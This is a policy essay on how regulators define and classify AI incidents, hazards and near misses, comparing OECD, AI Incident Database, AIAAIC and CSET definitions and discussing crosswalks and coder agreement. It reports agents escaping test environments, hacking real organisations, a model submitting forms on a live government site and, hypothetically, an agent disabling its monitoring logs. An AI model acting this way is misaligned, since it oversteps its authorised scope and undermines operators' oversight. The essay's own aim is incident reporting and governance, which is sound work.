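# A Shared Vocabulary for AI Incidents and Capabilities Across Regulators

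## Why regulators of the same AI models use different words

Dozens of public authorities oversee the same few AI models, and they use different terms for what goes wrong with them. One event may be a "serious incident" under European law, a device malfunction to a medical regulator and a security breach to a cybersecurity agency, while under California law the company may not have to report it. The authorities also describe capabilities differently, meaning what a model can do, whether or not it has done it. Most of these rules are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed its law on the most advanced models in 2025, and three US federal agencies defined an AI "control incident" in October 2026.

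The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A general-purpose model is built for many tasks, such as drafting letters, answering medical questions and writing software. It can also work as an agent, carrying out a series of steps with tools such as a web browser. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually rely on the computing power used in training. California's law covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The AI Act instead refers to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that risk above 10²⁵ operations, a threshold ten times lower.

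Developers sell access to these models to other companies, which build them into their own products. The same model might summarise patient records and suggest diagnoses in a hospital, screen loan applications at a bank, and write and run code for a software firm. The hospital's tool is probably a medical device, so the medical device regulator oversees it. The bank answers to its supervisor for every loan decision, whether a clerk or a program made it. If the coding agent breaks into another company's computers, the cybersecurity agencies get involved. Each of these sectoral regulators is responsible for one field, whatever technology people use in it, and none of them oversees the model itself. The newer AI laws put duties directly on the developer, which adds another layer of authorities.

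### Who oversees what

As of December 2026 the main bodies in the EU, the United States and Britain are these:

| Body | Task | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Oversees developers of general-purpose models and receives their reports of serious incidents | Demands documents and tests models; the Commission can fine developers |
| Market surveillance authorities in each EU country | Check AI systems on sale or in use in their country | Order corrections, withdrawals and recalls |
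| California Office of Emergency Services | Collects reports of "critical safety incidents" from frontier developers and the public | Collects and summarises; the state's attorney general sues for penalties |
| New York and Illinois | From the beginning of 2027, apply reporting laws close to California's | Require a report within 72 hours |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reviews medicines and medical devices, including diagnostic software | Refuses permission to sell; orders recalls |
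| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Oversees the safety of vehicles, including self-driving ones | Demands crash data; orders recalls |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices | Subpoenas companies and takes them to court |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Writes technical standards; its AI centre, CAISSI, tests frontier models | None over companies: its standards are voluntary |
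| Super Intelligence Force, at the White House | Works out federal policy on frontier AI | Advice and political pressure |
| UK sectoral regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and communications | Apply the existing law of their own field to AI | Those of each field, such as fines or the loss of a licence |

No federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), so any such duty has to come from the states. California acted first, with a statute known as SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the statute is meant to produce evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have followed that design. The federal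 administration prefers agreements with the companies to regulation, and the vice president praised that approach on 29 September 2026, when the White House unveiled an executive order and an industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

### What ties a word to its regulator

When an event meets a legal definition, a company may have to file a report, and an agency may gain the right to demand documents, order a recall or seek a fine. Because a broader definition gives an agency more power, legislatures fix the important terms, and two agencies cannot simply agree on better ones. NHTSA can order a recall over a safety defect, and the FTC can sue over an unfair or deceptive practice. Neither term was made for AI, and neither agency could drop its own without an act of Congress.

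The terms also depend on the harm each agency exists to prevent. Medical regulators look for injury to patients, and road regulators look for crashes. US cybersecurity law protects information and computer systems, so its definition of an incident depends on their confidentiality, integrity and availability, or on a breach of law or security policy. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose may do serious damage without meeting that definition. State laws on frontier models address rarer and larger harms. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois essentially share.

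Regulators also use different words because different people fill in their forms. Ward staff, compliance officers and security engineers each know the terms of their own trade, and a nurse asked how much computing power went into a model will leave the answer blank. The frontier laws rely mainly on reports from developers, a much smaller group. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this group is too small. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A frontier developer might never see such a worm, and so never report it. Mandatory reporting has revealed little even about the developers' own models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, observes that the public learned of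 recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

### Washington's disclosure process and the October practices

New vocabularies can diverge within days, even inside one government. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). In early October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force, and its other leaders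 include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon.

The Force's first case came from Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but the copy failed to load, and the model used the real form on the State Department's live site instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself, and the Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

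On 15 October the Force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Michael is to build the system through which laboratories report. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and other issues. Although the Force's warnings were stern, the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and the demand for disclosure is so far political rather than legal.

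The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their own guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Some are ordinary good security, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires. Others respond to the summer's events. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weak points in their surroundings, and to build ways of stopping an agent quickly. The last stage covers reporting to the affected parties, the government and the public.

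The agencies also defined the "SI control incident" that their practices address. It occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company. If an attacker plants instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The agencies distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's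 servers, but an agent that makes unauthorised payments may cause only a control incident.

The classification of the visa applications depends on which definition is used. Hoefer thinks they look a lot like a control incident, and the definition supports that reading, since the model left its practice environment and entered a live government process without instruction. Under a definition that requires harm, they would be a close call at most. The agencies use "near-miss" to mean a narrow escape from loss of control, while most safety work uses it to mean a narrow escape from injury or damage.

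The agencies' definition also does not match the list Michael is working from. A jailbreak by an outsider belongs on his list, but it is not a control incident under the agencies' definition because an adversary directed the model. Hoefer reads this as two efforts covering different things, with the Force looking broadly and the agencies more closely at one type of failure. That is fair, but a company must still work out how to describe a single event to each. The agencies have not settled how to grade events either. They ask each organisation to set its own severity scores and leave the subject to future work.

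Because the practices are voluntary, meeting the definition carries no penalty, so the agencies could include harmless events in it. Companies still take a risk by reporting. Hoefer warns that a candid account of which safeguards failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as it is to a safety researcher, and one of the Force's leaders runs an enforcement agency. The Force seems to have noticed this problem. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, it advised federal agencies in November to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report. Emergent is a software vendor, so this detail needs better confirmation. More organisations may also begin to report. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes a discussion on 12 November of how to encourage operators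 in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Those operators already report other events using their own sectors' terms.

It is uncertain who will maintain the federal definitions. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May. Its opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), cited a federal instruction to build AI into existing incident response doctrine. NIST's bulletin of 2 November on the same event, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), changed the name of the field from AI to SI. NIST says it still has to clarify, among other matters, how developers, deployers and users coordinate. Its AI centre, a co-author of the October practices, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Officials there were recently asked to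 report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Four jobs for coordination

Hoefer argues that policymakers need a shared way of describing failures before they can decide what to do about them. Whether that is right depends on what the regulators want to do together, and "coordination" can mean at least four different tasks.

Regulators may want to exchange reports, so that an authority that hears of an event tells others that need to know. The obstacle to this may have little to do with words. Fischer and Presta report that when one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. A better definition would not have shortened the delay unless it came with a deadline and a named recipient.

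Spotting a fault common to both sectors requires more from the reports. Suppose a new version of the model used by the hospital and the bank starts to obey instructions hidden in documents. The hospital's tool leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, and its maker reports a device malfunction. The bank's program approves a loan it should have refused, and the bank reports an operational failure. Both reports are correct, but an analyst could connect them only if both recorded which model was involved, and probably only if both described the fault, not just the damage, in comparable terms.

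Regulators may also want to spare companies duplicate filings by accepting a single report of each event. Similar definitions may not be enough to allow this. California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same definitions, but California allows 15 days for most reports and the other two will allow 72 hours, so a developer will still face different deadlines for one event.

The most demanding job for regulators is acting together, for example by jointly warning users or keeping a model out of service in several countries until its developer has corrected it. To do this, they have to agree on how bad an event was or how dangerous a capability is. They also have to know which action a term leads to in each country, since the same term may lead to a compulsory recall in one and a voluntary notice in another.

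Which of these four jobs need common words, and how many does each need? If all of them do, legislatures on both sides of the Atlantic will have to amend statutes they have only just passed. If a shared form or a translation table is enough for some of the jobs, regulators can start on those now.

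## What a shared vocabulary is made of

A "common taxonomy" of AI incidents can mean a shared definition, a shared set of categories, a shared form, a shared list of codes, or a table that translates between lists. Regulators can agree on any of these without the others, and each helps with a different part of their work.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to refill prescriptions and charge customers' cards. After the developer updates the model, the agent confuses two customers named Maria Lopez. It posts one woman's heart tablets to the other and charges the wrong card $60. The recipient sees an unfamiliar doctor's name on the box and takes none of the tablets. The medicines regulator records nothing because it counts only events that injure a patient, while the payments regulator records an incident because it counts any unauthorised charge.

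Here is what the two regulators would gain if they shared one element and nothing else:

| Shared element | What it is | They could | They could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A rule for which events count | Both count the mix-up, and both require a report of it | Say how many other incidents were mix-ups |
| Taxonomy | Categories for events that already count | Both use the category "mistaken identity" | Compare totals, since the medicines regulator never recorded this case |
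| Report format | The fields a report must contain | Forward reports to each other and find the model's name in the same place | Match reports by computer, if one names "the assistant" and another a version number |
| Code list | The permitted entries for a field | Write the same model version in the same way | Search for it, if one regulator's form has no field for the model |
| Crosswalk | A table that translates one taxonomy into another | Keep their own categories and read each other's | Translate exactly, where one category covers several of the other's |

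Definitions cause the most trouble between jurisdictions because they determine who must report what. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that governments will eventually have to reconcile their definitions, but that several taxonomies can usefully coexist. One can sort incidents by cause and another by harm, and a database can apply both. Even identical definitions don't settle how to count a failure that recurs, a question Sidhu and colleagues also raise. If the update confuses 300 pairs of customers before anyone notices, one regulator may log a single incident and the other 300, both consistent with the definition.

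*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification systems in medicine and government, describes an ideal taxonomy as one that sorts by a consistent principle, has no overlapping categories, and has a place for everything. Bowker and Star had found no working system that met these conditions and doubted that any could. The pharmacy case shows how easily categories can overlap. A list that contains both "mistaken identity" and "unauthorised payment" mixes causes with harms, and the Lopez mix-up belongs under both. Unless the rules allow two labels, the totals will depend on which one a clerk picks.

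A code list can name things without sorting them into categories. Bowker and Star compare a naming scheme of this kind to the street names of Paris, which follow no single principle and come from battles, trees, politicians and much else. A list of model versions would likewise give each version one name, and regulators might accept it fairly easily because no agency's powers depend on it.

Forms also need rules for filling them in. If two regulators ask for a "date" without saying which date they mean, the pharmacy may give one the day of the mix-up and the other the day it found out. A guide to library and museum records from the Getty, the art institution in Los Angeles, treats such rules as a separate kind of standard from the fields and the permitted terms.

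### The arithmetic of crosswalks

Regulators can adopt a crosswalk without changing the law, since each keeps its own categories. But someone has to draw up the tables that link the vocabularies. With a separate table for each pair, *n* vocabularies need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, so eight need 28. If each of the eight is instead linked to a common list, eight tables are enough.

Each change adds to the difference in work. A ninth regulator would need eight new tables under direct pairing and one under the common list. If one of the original eight revises its categories, somebody must redo seven tables under direct pairing and one under the common list. With only three vocabularies, though, both arrangements need three tables.

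These figures assume that each table works in both directions, which according to the Getty is true in only a few cases. The Getty's own crosswalk from library records to a scheme for describing works of art drops the publisher and the language, which matter for a book but seldom for a painting. If each direction needs its own table, the eight vocabularies require 56 tables when paired directly and 16 when connected through a common list.

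Translation through a common list can also lose detail that a direct table would keep. Suppose the medicines regulators of two countries both separate "wrong patient" from "wrong dose", while the common list has only "medication error". When the first regulator sends a "wrong patient" report through the common list, the second receives a "medication error" and cannot tell which of its own categories applies. To prevent this, the common list would have to be as detailed as the most detailed vocabulary it serves, which would make it long and hard to apply. St. Pierre and LaPlant (1998), in *Issues in Crosswalking Content Metadata Standards*, suggested that the bodies behind related standards could reduce the problem by first making their specifications consistent, which makes crosswalks between them easier to build.

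*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mismatches in a crosswalk for AI. It extends an MIT list of risk controls to also cover what companies and authorities do after an incident, and maps each new category to the closest existing ones. Withdrawing a feature after a failure overlaps with two of the older categories, and a company's denial of responsibility matches none.

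When categories overlap in both directions, pooled statistics suffer. Imagine that in one year the medicines regulator records 100 AI incidents and sorts them by cause, while the payments regulator records 150 and sorts them differently: 100 as "unauthorised payment" and 50 as "processing error". An unauthorised payment may stem from mistaken identity or from an agent that exceeded its instructions. A processing error may stem from mistaken identity or from a wrong calculation. The two regulators together then know only this:

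| Cause | Medicines regulator | Payments regulator | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | 40 | 0 to 150 | 40 to 190 |
| Exceeded instructions | 30 | 0 to 100 | 30 to 130 |
| Wrong calculation | 30 | 0 to 50 | 30 to 80 |
| All causes | 100 | 150 | 250 |

The total is exact, but mistaken identity could account for anywhere from 16% to 76% of it. An analyst could split each payments category evenly between its possible causes and publish a figure of 115 cases of mistaken identity. That figure looks precise but rests only on the assumption of an even split. Readers may never learn of the assumption, because there is no universal standard for describing how analysts combine such data (Huang, 2024, *A Unified Statistical and Computational Framework for Ex-Post Harmonisation of Aggregate Statistics*).

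Rereading the reports is better. If a clerk rereads a random 50 of the 150 payments reports and finds ten cases of mistaken identity, the best estimate for the two regulators together is about 70 cases, give or take roughly 15. The clerk can do this only if the payments regulator has kept the original descriptions, so a free-text field in the report format can make up for a poor crosswalk.

Differences in definition also make totals uncertain. Popchanovska and colleagues pooled 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, which define an incident differently, and did not remove duplicates across collections. The largest collection supplied 7,027 entries, so even if no collection lists an event twice, the number of separate events could be anywhere from 7,027 to 9,705.

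### Cohen's kappa: do people use the list alike?

Two offices can adopt the same list and still apply it differently. Bowker and Star imagine two clerks who enter data into one medical database. One thinks of abortion as a crime and leaves it out, while the other enters it as a routine procedure. Anyone who later counts abortions from the database gets a figure that combines the two practices, and can't tell this from the data.

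Researchers test for this by having two people classify the same cases separately. The percentage on which they agree is a poor guide, because people who choose at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p* − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p* is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each category. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance.

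An example in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes on kappa, can be adapted to incident reports. Two clerks read 100 reports and decide whether each is a case of mistaken identity. Both say yes to 10 and no to 70, and each says yes to another 10 that the other rejects, so they agree on 80%. Each says yes to a fifth of the reports, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.37. If one clerk is replaced by someone who answers no to everything, the two still agree on 80% of the reports, but kappa is 0. Under a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are good and anything up to 0.40 is fair or poor, though how much agreement is enough depends on what the classification is for.

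Rare categories are a particular problem. Suppose two coders each have a 95% chance of judging any given report correctly. By the formula in the same notes, kappa is 0.81 if half the reports truly belong to the category and only 0.25 if 2% do. The low value reflects a real difficulty, though some statisticians would blame the measure, since the coders are equally careful in both cases. Among 1,000 reports with 20 true cases, each coder would on average find 19 and wrongly add 49, so most of the reports they put in the category would not belong there. The same problem is likely to affect the events regulators worry about most, such as an agent escaping its operator's control, because these make up a small share of all AI incidents.

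A shorter list of categories sometimes improves agreement. In one example from the notes, a general practitioner and a health visitor graded the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent, with a kappa of 0.13. When the analysts merged the four grades into two, kappa rose to 0.31, which was still only fair agreement between two professionals who knew the same patients. In another example, merging "no" with "don't know" raised the percentage of agreement but slightly lowered kappa.

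Consistent classification of AI incidents depends heavily on the rules for borderline cases. Popchanovska and colleagues found that some responses to incidents could plausibly fit more than one of their categories, so they wrote rules for the likeliest overlaps. If a company shuts a system down and later restores it, for example, the shutdown gets one label and the restoration another. However, they left these rules out of their instructions to the language model that sorted the responses. In a small test in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on every one. Twenty cases are too few to show much, because two people who disagree on one case in seven would still agree on all 20 about one time in twenty. The two raters also settled the hard cases in the same way. When a model invented legal advice, both classified the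 event by its legal consequences and not by the model's error. A drug inspector and a bank examiner might be less likely than two engineers to share that habit.

The way people write reports matters too. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models voted on which of 20 entries each of 6,639 incidents belonged under. Most of the texts were security advisories, which read like engineering notes. The other 342 read like journalism, and the counts from them were less reliable. A common list would have the same problem if it had to cover both a developer's technical report and a patient's complaint.

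### Cooperation without consensus

If people do not reliably mean the same thing by a category, regulators may have to work together without full agreement. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) is a well-known sociological account of how that can succeed, based on the history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. Star and Griesemer wrote that "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

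The people who built the museum's collection wanted different things from it. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, was developing a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Annie Alexander, the heiress who paid for the museum, wanted a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Amateur naturalists liked collecting and cared about conservation, and trappers wanted money. Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which ruined the skull.

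Grinnell standardised how these people worked rather than trying to convert them to his theory. He set strict rules for preserving and labelling specimens and for recording where and when the collector had caught them. A collector could follow the rules without knowing any biology, and a biologist could use the result decades later. A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label is "just dead meat". An incident report that does not identify the model is similarly of little use. Grinnell also told his students to write full notes even when the details seemed to have little value, because nobody could foresee what later researchers would need.

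Star and Griesemer called the things that held this enterprise together boundary objects. A boundary object is loose enough for each group to use in its own way, yet stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. Their examples include the museum's store of specimens, from which each group could take what it needed, and the collectors' standard form. Another is the idea of a species, which described no single animal exactly but was useful to both amateurs and biologists. A fourth is the outline of California, which collectors filled with campsites and trails and biologists filled with ecological zones.

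In the pharmacy case, a short report giving the date, the model version and what the agent did could play this part. The medicines regulator would classify the incident as a dispensing error and the payments regulator as an unauthorised charge, and each could add details in its own files without the two having to settle which classification was correct.

The museum is only one successful case, and Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they tell its story more fully from the director's and patron's side than from the collectors'. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object"), objected that many writers had reduced the idea of a boundary object to flexible meaning. In her account, the shared object also needs a structure that suits the work, and people must move back and forth between its loose common form and their own stricter versions. By that standard,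 a word like "near-miss", which the US agencies use differently from most safety specialists, is not a boundary object just because everybody uses it.

Bowker and Star consider the concept most useful where the parties cooperate on fairly equal terms. Two national regulators may meet that condition, but a regulator and the company that fills in its form do not. At the museum, Grinnell could offer trappers money and amateurs scientific recognition, whereas a company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to a prosecutor. Star and Griesemer thought procedures that simply impose one group's view on the rest were "sure to fail". That seems too strong for public authorities, since tax offices impose their forms on everyone and still collect taxes. However, a regulator can more easily compel a company to complete a form than to supply notes as full as Grinnell wanted.

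A museum label also carried no legal weight. Grinnell could move a specimen from one subspecies to another without anyone losing a licence, while a regulator that reclassifies an event may create or remove a duty to report it. The museum had a single director for three decades, and he could insist on his own standards. Regulators that share a form have nobody in that position unless they appoint someone.

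Bowker and Star call systems on this scale "boundary infrastructure", meaning a network of boundary objects that serves many groups at once. Their example is a hospital's information system, which has to suit doctors, nurses, records clerks and government agencies. Nurses had to make serious concessions about the nature of their own data to get their work into such systems. A small state office that joins a reporting system designed by larger agencies could have to make similar concessions.

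## Incident, hazard and near miss

A shared report form needs a rule about which events to include, and most proposed rules use the word "incident". Sean McGregor runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures and misuse. He explained why he chose the word in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at NIST's May workshop. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intended harm, such as fraud with a cloned voice. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" do not describe events, and "crash" and "recall" are too specific. "Incident" covers all of these events but leaves open whether anyone has to be hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported no consensus on that point as of July 2025.

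### Four definitions

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, compared more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws before it published its own definitions. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

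- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems;
- violation of human rights, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss.

Because the definition covers development, a company can cause an incident before it releases anything, for example by infringing copyright when it trains a model. "Use" includes misuse, so an incident can occur without a malfunction. The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harms that result from a person's decision, such as when a doctor relies on a faulty summary.

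A serious incident involves a death; serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment; a serious violation of rights; or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means, so two countries that adopt the same text could classify the same event differently.

A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, so the term covers both an agent that almost deleted a hospital's records and a known weakness that nobody has exploited. The OECD also uses these definitions in its public collection of cases, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

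In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident more broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". They include allegations because the database's editors work from public sources and do not rule on whether every claim is true. An AI system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it.

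Near harm requires that a chain of events could readily have led to harm and that something outside the system prevented it. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power has caused near harm, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually has not, because its safeguard worked. The database uses "issue" for a risk that has not yet led to such an event.

AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, counts an event as an incident only if it is sudden and publicly known. The event must also be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that caused or could have caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote this definition, while *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives a version that does not mention harm. Read literally, either version would exclude a lending model that quietly discriminated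 for years. Regulators that wanted confidential reports could not require events to be publicly known.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, defines "AI harm" instead. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, distinguish a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which it did not but reasonably could have. A near miss is an issue in which harm was imminent and only luck or an unusual intervention prevented it. Both events and issues require a clear chain from the AI's behaviour to the harm. Hoffmann and Frase therefore do not count a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which an AI-run driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to set its brakes after maintenance. Sidhu and colleagues note that a later CSET report, co-written by Frase, uses "AI incident" for near misses too.

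| Term | Requires actual harm? | Accepts allegations? | Includes near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: "AI incident" | Yes | Not addressed | No, they are hazards |
| AI Incident Database: "AI incident" | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIAAIC: "AI incident" | No, potential harm is enough | Not addressed | Yes, if sudden and public |
| CSET: "harm event" | Yes | No, harm must be definite | No, they are harm issues |

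Hoffmann and Frase illustrate their categories with a self-driving car that fails to see a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car hits a pedestrian, the event is a harm event under CSET's definitions and an incident under the other three. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss under CSET's definitions, a hazard under the OECD's and an incident under the AI Incident Database's. If the junction is empty, it is an ordinary issue under CSET's definitions and again a hazard under the OECD's. It would probably be an issue in the database too, unless the editors decided that the empty road was the outside factor that prevented harm.

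No crosswalk between the OECD's terms and the database's can therefore be exact. The OECD's hazards include both issues and some incidents from the database. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) announced in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database would align its issues with the OECD's hazards. The October 2026 guide still uses "issue" and counts near harm as an incident.

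### Three hard cases

Suppose a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a poisonous gas, and the person never uses them. This would be a hazard under the OECD's definition and probably an issue under CSET's. Atherton and McGregor treat a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a product error. The chatbot case would become a near miss if the person started mixing the chemicals and a neighbour intervened. The definitions mostly agree here, but the developer may be unable to apply them because its logs don't show what the person did next.

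The definitions diverge more when an agent misbehaves inside a test. An agent might, for example, switch off the logging its developer uses to monitor it, and engineers might discover this the next day, before the agent has affected anything outside the test. The AI Incident Database would normally leave the case out, since it excludes errors that stay inside testing. CSET would call it an issue, and the OECD would call it a hazard if the same behaviour could plausibly cause harm elsewhere. Under the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, it would probably be a control incident.

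*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a definition of an incident that does not depend on harm. Before releasing a system, a developer would write a "national security case", and any event that weakened a claim in it would be an incident. If the developer had claimed that its agents could not tamper with their logs, a test in which an agent did so would count. This would make reporting more predictable, but a developer that claimed little would have few incidents to report.

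A third difficulty is that the AI's part in a known harm can be uncertain. Suppose doctors working alone miss 10 of every 100 tumours on a set of scans. With a faulty AI tool they miss 15, and the tool never helps them find one they would otherwise have missed. The tool is responsible for five of the 15 missed tumours, but nobody can tell which five. For each missed tumour, the chance that the tool caused the miss is one in three. No single case qualifies under the database's test, because each of these tumours would probably have been missed anyway.

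Atherton and McGregor would treat a study showing the pattern as an issue, since it identifies no particular event. The OECD's definition, which includes a "series of events" and indirect harm, could cover the whole group. Paeth and colleagues point out that some questions of this kind cannot be answered, because establishing a cause means knowing what would have happened without the AI, and the system's logs may be incomplete or lost. The database handles doubt by attributing claims to their sources and reclassifying or removing a record if the evidence of AI involvement is discredited. A regulator would need a similar way to record a suspected cause and revise it later.

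### One incident or a thousand?

People who agree that something counts as an incident may still disagree about where it begins and ends. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since families fell into debt and many children went into foster care. An editor could record one long incident or a separate incident for each family.

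Under the database's rules, an incident normally takes the date of the event or of the first harm, and later lawsuits, recalls and investigations belong to the same record. Editors may also record both a disinformation campaign and a single deepfake within it, if the deepfake is worth finding on its own. This helps researchers find particular cases, but anyone adding up the records will count the deepfake twice.

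*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) addresses the problem of repetition, using facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints as an example. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but none documented the software misidentifying a Palestinian. Editors could have treated the system's existence as a violation of rights, but then they would have had to ask whether human guards would have caused the same harm without it. McGregor and colleagues proposed filing such reports as issues instead of rejecting them or treating them as incidents.

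If every misidentification came to light, investigating each one separately would overwhelm the AI Incident Database's editors. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on record. Each event gets an identifier that combines the issuing authority, the incident number and the variant number. For example, AIID:500.7 would be variant 7 of incident 500 in the AI Incident Database. A country could replace "AIID" with its own code, so that several databases could refer to each other's cases without confusion.

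A fault that harms people in 1,000 deployments of one product becomes one incident with 999 variants. Engineers can see that there is one fault to repair, and statisticians can still count 1,000 harmful events. However, Atherton and McGregor allow a separate incident where grouping would hide important differences between the people or places involved.

Variants work less well when one model's fault affects more than one sector, as with the hospital's missing allergy and the bank's bad loan. The harms are different, and the systems may be too, since the database defines a system to include the surrounding software and workflow. The two events would be separate incidents, and an editor would link them as "related" only if the editor knew they shared a model.

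### Whether near misses should count

Aviation is the best-known case for counting near misses. An aviation accident involves death, injury or substantial damage, while lesser events are incidents. In an example from Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, a small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them. Aviation's "incident" is therefore closer to the OECD's "hazard" than to its "incident". The AI Incident Database reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and attributes the drop to decades of improvements to safety systems and training. The figure does not show how much of the drop came from studying near misses.

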